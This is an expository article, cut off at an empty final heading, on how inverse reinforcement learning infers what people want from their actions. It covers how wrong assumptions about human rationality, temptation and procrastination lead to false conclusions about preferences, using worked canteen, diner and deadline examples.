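# Models of human behaviour in AI systems that infer what people want

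## Inferring what people want from what they do

Some AI systems infer what people want from what they do. A navigation service can estimate how drivers weigh time against tolls or scenery from the routes they take, and developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Because the data show only actions, a system needs an assumption about how wants produce them. It might assume that people always choose what they value most, that they usually do, or that they do except when they are tired. If the assumption is wrong, the system can record every action correctly and still reach a false conclusion about what the person wants.

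Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that most directly studies how to infer what people want from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a given numerical score, whereas IRL starts with behaviour and looks for a score that would explain it. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1970s, calling it discrete choice analysis. Cognitive scientists study how people infer one another's goals and beliefs from their actions, and model this as inverse planning.

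### Rewards, policies and planners

Researchers in IRL and economics usually describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, lists the parts of an MDP: the states the person can be in; the actions open to them in each state; the probabilities of each possible next state, which depend only on the present state and action (hence "Markov"); a reward for each action in each state; and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the further off it lies. A constant discount factor is an assumption about people, since many discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. For a taxi driver, the state might be the stretch of road the cab is on, the actions the possible turns at the next junction, and the reward a negative number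 that combines the time, fuel and stress of the stretch that follows.

The reward function, which the system tries to infer, describes numerically how much a person values each outcome or action. A policy describes what the person would do in every situation, with probabilities where their behaviour varies. The planner is the process, including its biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. Two drivers with the same reward function can still drive differently if one of them plans only two turns ahead.

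A generative model of behaviour takes a person's wants, beliefs and mental limits and gives a probability for each action they might take. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call this a forward model. It could predict which way a driver will turn if she wants to reach the airport quickly and believes the bridge is closed. An inverse model works in the other direction, inferring what she wants and believes from the fact that she turned away from the bridge. Since the inverse model uses the forward model, any mistake about how people decide carries over into the conclusions about what they want.

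### Running the model backwards

The tool for turning a forward model around is Bayes' rule. For a candidate reward function R and some observed actions, it reads:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the plausibility of R before anyone has seen the person act. The generative model gives the likelihood, P(actions | R), which is the probability that a person with reward function R would have acted this way. Multiplying the two for every candidate R, and rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives the posterior, the plausibility of each candidate given the observed actions.

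The likelihood needs a formula, and nearly everyone in the field uses the same one. Under noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

Here U(a) is the value of option a to the person. Where actions have later consequences, as in an MDP, U(a) is the long-run value of the action, not just its immediate reward. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity they always choose the best option (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*). If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, a person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 takes it 95% of the time.

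With two options, the formula implies that the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is β(U(A) − U(B)). Choices therefore reveal only the product of β and the difference in value. A researcher without other information can set β to 1, which just changes the units of value. Ghosal and colleagues note that much earlier work did this, often by leaving β out.

The shortcut causes problems when the rewards have a fixed scale, or when one reward function has to explain several kinds of behaviour. Showing a robot how to do a task may be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better, so the same person may need a low β for demonstrations and a high one for comparisons. Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, because a system that assumes people choose almost perfectly treats their mistakes as strong evidence of what they want. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person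 makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

### One set of choices, three preferences

Suppose a canteen offers two dishes every day. Dish A is at the top of the menu and dish B is on the back. Over ten days a customer orders A eight times and B twice.

The odds of the customer choosing A over B are 8 to 2, or 4, so under the noisy rationality model, βΔU = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. This implies that the customer prefers A fairly strongly.

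Suppose that on half of the days the customer never turns the menu over, and so orders A whatever they think of B. If s is the chance that they order A when they see both dishes, the overall chance of A is 0.5 + 0.5s. For this to equal 0.8, s must be 0.6. Only the days when they see both dishes are evidence of their preference, and the odds of A on those days are 0.6 to 0.4. This gives βΔU = ln 1.5 = 0.41, which is still a preference for A but a much weaker one.

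If the customer overlooks B on 70% of days, the same calculation gives 0.7 + 0.3s = 0.8, so s is one third. This means the customer orders B two times out of three when they see both dishes. βΔU is now ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the inferred preference has reversed to favour B.

| How often the customer overlooks B | Chance of ordering A after seeing both | βΔU | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 1.39 | A |
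| Half of the time | 60% | 0.41 | A, weakly |
| 70% of the time | 33% | −0.69 | B |

If the customer overlooks B with probability q, then βΔU = ln((0.8 − q)/0.2). The inferred preference is zero at q = 0.6. Above q = 0.8, no preference fits the observed share, because even a customer who strongly preferred B would order A more than 80% of the time.

All three rows give an 80% chance of A on any given day, so they fit the ten orders equally well. Even ten thousand orders in the same proportion would only make the 80% estimate more precise, without helping to show which row is correct. Theorists have since proved much more general versions of this result.

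Suppose a system uses Bayes' rule to infer which of two dishes a customer prefers from ten days of orders, eight of A and two of B. It starts with both preferences equally likely and assumes that a customer who sees both dishes orders the favourite 80% of the time. If its model assumes the customer always sees both, each order of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4 and each order of B divides them by 4, so the final odds are 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1 for A. If the model instead includes a 70% chance of overlooking B each day, orders of A become weak evidence, because even a customer who prefers B would usually order A. Each order of B still divides the odds in favour of A by 4, and the same ten days favour B by about 3 to 1.

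This is a case of misspecification, meaning that the true process behind the data is not among those the model allows. Ordinary noise, such as a customer sometimes pointing at the wrong dish, produces errors in both directions, and a well-chosen β can account for them. Overlooking B is a systematic bias towards A, so the errors do not average out, and a longer record only increases the system's confidence in the wrong answer.

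Another kind of evidence could help. The canteen could print both dishes side by side and see whether orders of A stay at 80%, drop to 60% or fall to 33%. But this test works only if the new menu stops the customer from overlooking a dish and doesn't change the customer's tastes, which is again an assumption about how the customer decides.

### Where the standard assumption came from

The idea of noisy rationality predates its use in AI. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a certain strength for a person, and that the chance of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. If the strength is exp(βU), Luce's rule becomes the formula above. In ACCESS Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden described drawing on Luce and on earlier ideas from Thurstone and Marschak to build a practical method for data on real choices, now known as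 the multinomial logit model. According to the Nobel Prize organisation's page *Daniel L. McFadden*, the method helped to predict how many people would use public transport. In 1987 John Rust extended the model from single choices to sequences of choices in an MDP.

Economists and computer scientists arrived at the same noisy-rational formula but interpret its randomness differently. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, people always choose the option with the highest total value, but the analyst cannot see part of that value. If the unseen parts follow a certain bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the formula follows exactly. The Bayesian version of IRL that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007 treats the randomness as error on the person's part. The difference hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a good deal for an assistant. On the economists' reading,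 B really was the better lunch for the canteen customer on the two days they ordered it. On the other reading, those orders were slips that a helpful assistant would prevent.

IRL began with a stricter assumption. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which amounts to an infinite β. They found that even then, any given policy is optimal under many reward functions, always including one that is zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes how Ng and Russell chose among the candidates. They preferred reward functions that make the best action beat the next best by a wide margin and that give a nonzero reward to only a few states. These are sensible rules of thumb,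 but they are not based on evidence about people. Ng and Russell also named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

The field soon moved to the noisy version. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues took the most influential step in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They described each route through a road network by its features, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, and looked for a probability distribution over routes that matched the average features of the routes people took. Because many distributions do this, they chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumptions. They showed that under this distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They thus derived the noisy-rational formula from a principle for handling ignorance, without making any claim about psychology.

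They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. Given only the start and end of a trip outside its training data, the model predicted a route that shared on average 79% of its distance with the driver's own, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The learned reward function expressed turns and types of road as penalties in seconds, which a route planner can use. However, the study measured only prediction and did not independently check whether those penalties matched the drivers' real preferences.

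Noisy rationality can itself be modelled in different ways. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. A driver who chooses noisily among whole routes takes each with a probability of one third, while a driver who chooses noisily at each junction takes the separate route with a probability of one half and each of the other two with a probability of one quarter. A system that assumed the wrong model would mistake an effect of the map's layout for a preference for certain roads. On the taxi data, the junction-by-junction model scored 77%, close enough to the whole-route model's score that predictive accuracy alone is weak evidence for either as an account of how drivers think.

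Ziebart later revised the method for settings where chance affects what happens next. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called that revision the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

A designer could avoid much of this by training a system to imitate people directly, without deciding which actions express a want and which are mistakes. Ng and Russell proposed inferring the reward function instead because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

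The practical case for transfer is strong. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk from demonstrations and then lost the use of two legs. A system trained by imitation failed completely, but one that had learned a reward function could use it to develop a crawling gait. Economists use inferred preferences in the same way, to predict how people will respond to untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there is little record of what people do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in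 Google Maps. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

A system with the right reward function can also do better than the person it learned from. A driver who doesn't know about a short cut will never demonstrate it, so a perfect copy of that driver will never take it, but a planner with the driver's reward function and a good map will.

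Both benefits depend on correctly separating what people want from the mistakes they make. A machine that copies the canteen customer will order A on eight days in ten, which matches the customer's behaviour under the old menu whichever row of the table is true. A machine that infers a preference and acts on it will order the same dish every day. If it assumes the customer is attentive, it will order A, but if the customer in fact overlooks B 70% of the time, A is the dish they like less. Rawat and Rust give a similar warning about economic models, which often fix the reward of one action in advance so that the others can be calculated. If the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly while its rewards, and possibly its predictions for new policies, are wrong.

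AI safety researchers noticed early that the assumed model of the person could be changed. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) suggested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as one way for a system to acquire human values, by inferring the preferences of a "rational or nearly rational actor". They added that other approaches could start from different assumptions about the actor's cognitive model, but they did not say which, and the choice is hard. Ho and Griffiths point out that the theory of rational choice applies to any new situation but is false of people, as psychologists have documented since the 1970s. The many biases those psychologists catalogued describe people better, but give little guidance on which bias will appear in a setting no one has studied.

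## A diner who gives in to temptation

People infer what others want from their actions many times a day, and cognitive scientists have proposed that they do it by inverse planning. If so, the way people interpret each other's predictable mistakes may suggest how a machine should interpret them. For example, few people would conclude that a friend who breaks a diet never wanted to keep it.

### Observers as inverse planners

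In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested the proposal with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told 16 participants that the dot was an alien heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the average ratings with the output of a noisy-rational model, in which each step carries a small penalty and the alien usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty.

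In some mazes, a wall had a gap that gave a shortcut to B. When the alien walked round such a wall, participants thought it was less likely to be heading for B than when the wall was solid, since it would have used the gap to get there. The model also gave B a lower probability in these cases.

The model matched people's ratings more closely when the alien could change its goal. This version correlated with the ratings at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. The fixed-goal version could explain a change of direction only as noise, so it fitted best with a rationality parameter β of 0.5. The changing-goal version fitted best with a β of 2, because a change of goal could explain many of those turns.

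The advantage over cruder methods was small in this experiment. Guessing the goal that the alien had last moved towards gave a correlation of 0.96, because most of the animations had one obvious interpretation. This rule failed mainly when the latest steps fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier path could distinguish between them.

Observers might also infer preferences without any idea of how others decide, by relying on surface cues such as how many alternatives a person turned down. Jern, Lucas and Kemp compared the two accounts in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*. They asked 43 students to rank 47 cards, each showing a choice between bags of sweets, by how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. Choosing that sweet alone over a bag of four others is strong evidence, while choosing a bag of four that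 includes it over a single other sweet is weak evidence, since almost anyone would take the bigger bag.

The inverse model added up the values of the sweets in each bag, assumed a noisy-rational choice between bags, and applied Bayes' rule. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) reported in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* that the model's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98. The rival model combined up to ten surface cues. For most students, it matched the inverse model only with at least four cues, and for 14 students a weighted sum of all ten still did worse.

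The result was less clear when the researchers replaced the sweets with electric shocks and asked 42 other students which choices suggested that a person could tolerate a particular shock. The correlation fell to between 0.90 and 0.93, depending on the version of the inverse model, and the students agreed less with one another. Nine of them fell into groups whose rankings the surface cues explained better. People seem to judge wants more consistently in situations they know well, which matters for any study that uses their judgements as a standard.

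In another experiment, Jern and colleagues found that observers did not expect others to choose perfectly. But Jern and colleagues, like Baker and colleagues, modelled imperfect choice as noise, which cannot correct for a systematic bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a student who misses a deadline. A noisy-rational model gives no way to tell whether the student underestimated or overestimated the work.

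Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, replaced some of the noise with two specific weaknesses. The person in their model can have false beliefs and can abandon a plan when temptation is close.

### Hyperbolic discounting and two kinds of planner

The model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose a step is a day and k is 1. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, the person compares 100 with 110/2, or 55, and takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the person compares 100/31, or 3.23, with 110/32, or 3.44, and prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, the comparison is again 100 against 55, and the person takes the $100 instead.

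Discounting by a constant factor never produces this reversal, because every extra step of delay removes the same fraction of the value. Under hyperbolic discounting, that fraction shrinks as the delay grows. In slides for a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues show a curve on which the first step of delay removes two thirds of a reward's value, while the fifth removes less than 20% of the value that remains.

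What a person will do depends both on discounting and on whether they foresee their change of mind. Evans and colleagues adopted the distinction between naive and sophisticated planners from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh the options as they do now, while a sophisticated planner knows how their future self will choose and plans accordingly.

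The paper illustrates the difference with two imaginary diners, Alice and Beth, who walk across a small grid of streets to find a meal. Both prefer the vegetarian café to the doughnut shop, which has one branch near the starting point and another beside the shortest route to the café. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route, reaches the doughnut shop beside it and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids that branch and reaches the café.

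Alice's path is odd for someone who plans well. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to the nearer branch, and if she had wanted the café, she could have kept walking.

### The choice equations

The model uses two equations that refer to each other. The first is the noisy-rational rule, with an added term for delay:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

Here s is the diner's situation, a is an action, and d is how many steps ahead the diner is imagining that action. EU is the action's expected value as it looks from the present. (Evans and colleagues write α where this formula has β.) The second equation says how to work out EU:

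EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The first term is the immediate reward of the action, discounted for its delay. The second is the average value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the next action. To value a step towards the café, the diner imagines each later step until the meal is over. If k is 0, nothing is discounted and the equations describe an ordinary noisy-rational planner.

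The naive and sophisticated diners differ only in how they predict a′. A naive diner predicts it from P(a′ | s′, d + 1), as though the delay she sees today would still apply when she acts. A sophisticated diner predicts it from P(a′ | s′, 0). Since d is 0 whenever either diner acts, only the sophisticated one predicts her own behaviour correctly.

False beliefs need one more change. The diner no longer knows the situation s, and instead has a probability for each possibility, p(s). On seeing something new, o, she updates by Bayes' rule:

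p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

She then averages the expected value of each action over the situations she thinks possible. A diner who is 90% sure that a noodle shop is open will act almost as if she were certain, and may walk there only to find it closed. The system observing her may have information that the shop is closed, but it must still predict her actions from her beliefs, because she uses them to plan.

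### What a single detour implies

Alice's behaviour narrows down what she could want, and a simplified version of her walk shows by how much. Suppose a single road leads from her home, with a doughnut shop after 3 steps and the café after 5. Alice books a table at the café, sets off, and stops at the doughnut shop. The booking replaces the nearer branch as a sign of where she meant to go. Let V be the value to her of the café meal, D the value of the doughnut, and k = 1.

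At home, the café counts for V/6 and the doughnut for D/4. A naive planner books the table if V/6 > D/4, which means V > 1.5D. At the shop door, the doughnut counts in full, while the café is still 2 steps away and counts for V/3. Alice goes in if D > V/3, which means V < 3D. The café meal must therefore be worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much to her as the doughnut she ate.

With V at 20 and D at 10, for instance, the two discounted values change as follows:

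| Steps from home | Café | Doughnut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 (at the shop door) | 6.7 | 10.0 |

A model that allows only noise cannot explain the walk this way. It gives each option the same value at home as at the door, so either the booking or the doughnut must be a slip. If the model is fitted only to what Alice ate, the inference is that she likes doughnuts more. If it is fitted to both choices, they cancel out, and the best explanation is that she is indifferent or chooses at random. Even then, the chance of a booking followed by a doughnut is only 25%. A naive planner with the values in the table and a β of 1 would make the same two choices 67% of the time.

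Beth's choice of the longer walk similarly limits how large V can be relative to D. Suppose a back road reaches the café in 6 steps without passing the shop. Beth knows that she would stop for a doughnut on the main road, so at home she is really choosing between a doughnut, worth D/4, and the café by the back road, worth V/7. She takes the back road if V is more than 1.75D. But if V were more than 3D, she could trust herself to walk past the shop and would have no reason to take the longer route.

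All these limits depend on k, which an observer does not know either. For Alice, the ratio of V to D must lie between (1 + 5k)/(1 + 3k) and 1 + 2k. That range is 1.4 to 2 when k is 0.5, and about 1.6 to 5 when k is 2. Alice could therefore love the café very strongly, but only if she is also very impatient. When k is 0, no ratio fits, because a perfect planner with stable values would never do what Alice did.

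### Inferring beliefs, biases and preferences together

Because these quantities depend on one another, Evans and colleagues infer them together. They consider every combination of the values the diner places on each restaurant, the diner's beliefs about which are open, the type of planner (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), k and β. Every value within fixed limits starts out equally likely. For each combination, the choice equations give the probability of the observed path, and Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a posterior. The possible values form a grid small enough for a computer to go through every combination.

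The diner is a short program in WebPPL, a programming language that does Bayesian inference automatically. The discounting takes up only part of one line, so a researcher can try another bias by editing the diner, without devising a new method of inference.

In the paper, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent food that is especially tempting at close range. Given Alice's path, the model infers either that she is naive or that her choices are very noisy. If she is naive, it infers that she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to have resisted them.

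Beth's path has another possible explanation if the observer does not know what she believes. Her longer route also leads to a noodle shop, which is closed in this version of the example. She might be avoiding the doughnuts, or she might have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. The model allows for both explanations and links inferences about Beth's tastes to inferences about her beliefs. Her path suggests that she likes noodles if she was fairly sure the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she thought the shop was closed.

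### Two doughnuts and one café meal

The most direct test of the method used three walks by the same diner, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's longer route to the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. Temptation can explain the two visits to the doughnut shop, but a diner who just loved doughnuts would have had little reason to take the longer route to the café.

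Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people and asked which place the diner preferred. They report that 54% chose the café, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points. But with 50 people, 7 points is about one standard error. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide, from 40% to 68%, so the result does not show that most people would choose the café.

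The result counts against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice to be the favourite, since nearly everyone would then have answered "doughnuts". But people who were guessing would also have split about evenly. The 0.59 is the model's confidence in an answer, whereas the 54% is the share of people who gave it. The model's figure also depends on the researchers' choice of prior. When they made very noisy behaviour less likely, the probability that the diner preferred the café rose above 0.59.

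In two other experiments, people explained the walks, which gives some idea of whether they were guessing. In one, 120 participants watched two walks that suggested the diner preferred the café, then saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the diner had accurate information about the restaurants. They then scored, from 1 to 3, the four explanations that people had written most often in a pilot study. Participants gave the highest scores to temptation for Alice's path and to avoiding temptation for Beth's, ahead of alternatives such as a wish for variety.

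This shows that people readily see temptation in such behaviour. But they already knew the diner's preference from the earlier walks and inferred the weakness from it. A system that learns what people want has to infer the preference itself, from behaviour that may reflect weakness.

In the other explanation experiment, the participants (31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's) had seen no earlier walks, and the diner might have been misinformed. They wrote explanations in their own words, which the researchers sorted into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". One participant wrote of Alice's path that "the temptation was too much to fight", but false beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or might have liked the further one better.

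The model also ranked temptation below false beliefs and preferences, because temptation explains the path only within a narrow range of values. In the simplified walk, if V and D can each be anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability, V falls between 1.5D and 3D in only one sixth of the combinations. An explanation that fits so few cases gets less support from the same path than one that fits many, even if it fits perfectly when the values are right. This is reasonable for a single walk by a stranger, but it means a system needs either several observations or some prior knowledge of a person before it can confidently conclude that they gave in to temptation.

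Evans and colleagues note that the model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations. That is a weak test, because the only remaining category was "other". Both also ranked temptation below the other two main explanations, which is more informative, but the proportions are rough because the samples had 31 and 40 participants.

### People as the yardstick

None of these experiments compared the model's answer with what a real diner wanted. Alice and Beth are paths on a map, so the model's answers could only be compared with other people's interpretations of those paths. Evans and colleagues defend this by saying that people are experts at reading one another in simple, familiar settings. That is plausible for choosing lunch but less so for settings that people rarely meet, as the students' disagreements about electric shocks suggest. Yet a preference-learning system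 would be most useful for decisions that are hard for other people to judge. Evans and colleagues list better standards of evaluation and more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

Human judges could also share a mistake. If they are too quick to see weakness of will in someone who eats doughnuts, a model that matches their judgements will be too. Researchers could check this by asking real diners before lunch, at the shop door and the next day what they wanted, but they would still have to decide which answer to believe. Evans and colleagues treat the diner's preferences as the values before any discounting, which in effect favours what Alice wanted when she booked the table over what she wanted at the door.

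The map also made the task easier by showing which options the diner had. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, describe inverse planning as a standard model of how people understand others, but note that in most tests the experimenter fixes the available actions and their costs in advance. In everyday life an observer must first work out what the options were. Two people who share a burrito are probably close, for example, unless the food truck had only one left. Chen and colleagues used language models to suggest what else the people in a story could have done, then applied an inverse-planning model to those options. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, this method captured people's inferences about desires, surroundings and relationships. It extends inverse planning to less artificial settings, but its planner still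 chooses actions by their expected value, so it adds no new kinds of human error.

### The planners the model leaves out

Evans and colleagues allowed only three types of planner, each of which could also have false beliefs. They left out the possibility that Alice changed her mind. She may have wanted the café when she set out and a doughnut ten minutes later, without any weakness of will. Baker and colleagues had found that people's judgements fitted a model with changing goals better than one with a fixed goal. The distinction matters for an assistant because suggesting the back road would help Alice if she was tempted, but annoy her if she had changed her mind.

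Other researchers have modelled different sources of error. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) describes a person whose choices come from the interaction of a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. A learner that assumes this person is rational can infer the wrong goals and recommend changes that leave the person worse off. The Alignment Forum post *What are biases anyway* reports that there are many ways to build toy agents with preferences and biases, none of which seems very universal.

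Even the paper's hyperbolic discounting model may be too simple, because it gives each diner a single k for every walk. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured people's discounting repeatedly and found that it varied systematically within the same person. If Alice is more impatient on some days than on others, a model with a constant k has to treat the difference as noise or as a change in how much she likes the food.

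A researcher can add any of these planners to the program, but each one adds another possible explanation for the same walk. With only three types, the model could attribute Alice's doughnut to a lapse or to noise. With more, it might not have been able to identify which meal she preferred, so its answer depends on the restriction to these planners as well as on her behaviour. Evans and colleagues also applied their model to procrastination, where the harm done by leaving out the right planner is easier to measure.

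## A writer who delays a paper: good predictions, wrong preferences

A writer called Alice has nine days to finish a paper. She relaxes for eight and does the work on the ninth. A system that learns from behaviour can easily infer that she doesn't care about the paper. Steinhardt and Evans used this example in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) as part of a broader argument that a model can predict people's actions well and still be wrong about what they want.

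### Nine days of waiting

In the simulation, Alice chooses each day whether to work or wait. Waiting has an immediate reward of 0. Working has an immediate reward of −1 (w = −1) and later brings her a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer earn R. The system is given w and the penalty, and has to infer R, which represents how much she cares about the paper.

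A perfectly rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or never. If R is more than 1, the paper is worth the effort and delay only adds to the penalty. If R is less than 1, the paper isn't worth writing. A system that assumes she is rational will therefore take each day of waiting as evidence that R is below 1.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two models. One made the usual IRL assumption that Alice plans optimally apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, this model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she did the work on the last day, the model's estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had been nine days earlier, before any observations, because the model now explained the whole sequence as noise.

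The other model allowed that Alice might discount hyperbolically, like the diner who gave in to doughnuts. It inferred R, the noise and the discounting together, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

A simplified calculation shows how discounting can produce the delay. Suppose writing the paper takes 1 unit of effort and brings a reward R one day later, Alice's impatience k is 1, and the late penalty is small enough to ignore. Working today is worth R/2 − 1 to her, while working tomorrow looks worth R/3 − 1/2, so she prefers tomorrow whenever R is less than 3. On the last day she can't postpone any further, and she works if R is more than 2. If she is naive and R is between 2 and 3, she will put the paper off eight times and then write it.

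During those eight days, a model that has inferred she doesn't care will predict that she waits, and every prediction will be correct. An assistant using that model might take the paper off her to-do list on day seven, when a reminder would be more useful.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

*Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, a companion post by Steinhardt, explains the general problem. Wants are latent variables, quantities that a model uses but nobody observes. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded actions. It cannot compare the inferred wants with the real ones, because the real ones are not in the data. With enough suitable data, the inferred wants will usually be right anyway, but this is not guaranteed if the model is misspecified.

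One of Steinhardt's examples is a straight line fitted to points on a curve. The best line depends on which stretch of the curve the points come from, and more points from the same stretch will not make the line fit elsewhere. Another example is a shopper who buys cold drinks on warm days, in a data set that doesn't record the temperature. A model might attribute the purchases to another factor that varies with the weather, or infer that the shopper hardly cares which drink they get. It can still predict purchases well as long as conditions stay similar.

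A reader who commented on the post objected that a capable system would not keep fitting a line to an obvious curve, but would try other kinds of model until one fitted. That approach can work when the data show that something is wrong, as it did for Alice once the researchers added discounting. But, as with the canteen customer, several models may fit equally well and imply different preferences.

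Procrastination is an example of this. The simulation fixed the burden of working at 1 every day, but a real person may wait because today is busy and tomorrow may be easier. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies what an analyst can learn when this burden varies and the analyst sees only the timing of the task. It uses a simpler model of impatience than hyperbolic discounting. In this model, a person multiplies everything in the future by a fixed present-bias factor, where 1 means no bias.

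In one example, two people each have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, while the other has a present-bias factor of 0.8 and faces a somewhat different spread of daily costs. Their chances of paying on any given day, if they have not already paid, differ by less than half a percentage point. Both have a chance of just above 73% on the last day, so a rush at the deadline is not a reliable sign of bias.

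In another example, a person with no present bias had five days to do a task. The analyst knew the exact chance of completion each day, as well as the average and spread of the payoffs, but assumed the wrong shape for their distribution. A normal distribution gave a present-bias factor of about 0.82 and fitted the behaviour almost perfectly. An extreme-value distribution, which economists often use to derive the noisy-rational formula, gave 0.56. An analyst who chose the better-fitting of the two would have inferred a bias that did not exist.

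Heidhues and Strack also proved a general result for people who either foresee their own impatience perfectly or don't foresee it at all. If the chance of doing the task never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any degree of present bias, some distribution of payoffs can explain the behaviour. The analyst can learn more by also knowing what the person would pay each day to keep the option of doing the task later. In Heidhues and Strack's example, twenty days of data can then pin down the bias if the analyst knows the person's long-run discount factor, but five days of data are almost no help.

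Real students show a similar variety of possible explanations. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, examined the records of 173 psychology students who had to take part in at least seven hours of research studies over a 16-week semester. They found that three different mechanisms could each produce late work in simulations:

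- The student discounts the course credit because it arrives at the end of the semester.
- The student discounts future effort more steeply than future rewards, and so keeps postponing the planned start.
- The student does not discount at all, but is waiting for an interesting study to come up.

The researchers compared the simulated patterns with the students' records by eye and did not fit the models to individual students, so they showed only that each explanation is plausible. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, had found that students who discounted future rewards more also tended to procrastinate more. This supports discounting as part of the explanation, but a correlation across students does not establish why any particular student is late.

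### Actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans list three things besides impatience that a model can get wrong: the actions open to the person, the information they have and their long-term plans.

Suppose an office worker takes the stairs every day because the lift requires a key card she doesn't have. A system that assumes she could use the lift will infer that she likes stairs or dislikes lifts. The system also has to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels the blow as an ordinary action treats it as evidence of the pilot's values, and the video doesn't record the mental process that could show whether this is right.

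Their example of missing information is a person who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. If the system assumes the person knew, it will infer that they wanted a walk and not a drink. Adding beliefs to the model, as Evans and colleagues did for their diners, can correct this error. Forgetting is harder to model. Someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it may appear to want to reset passwords, and a standard model of beliefs doesn't explain well why people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

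### Options the person never considered

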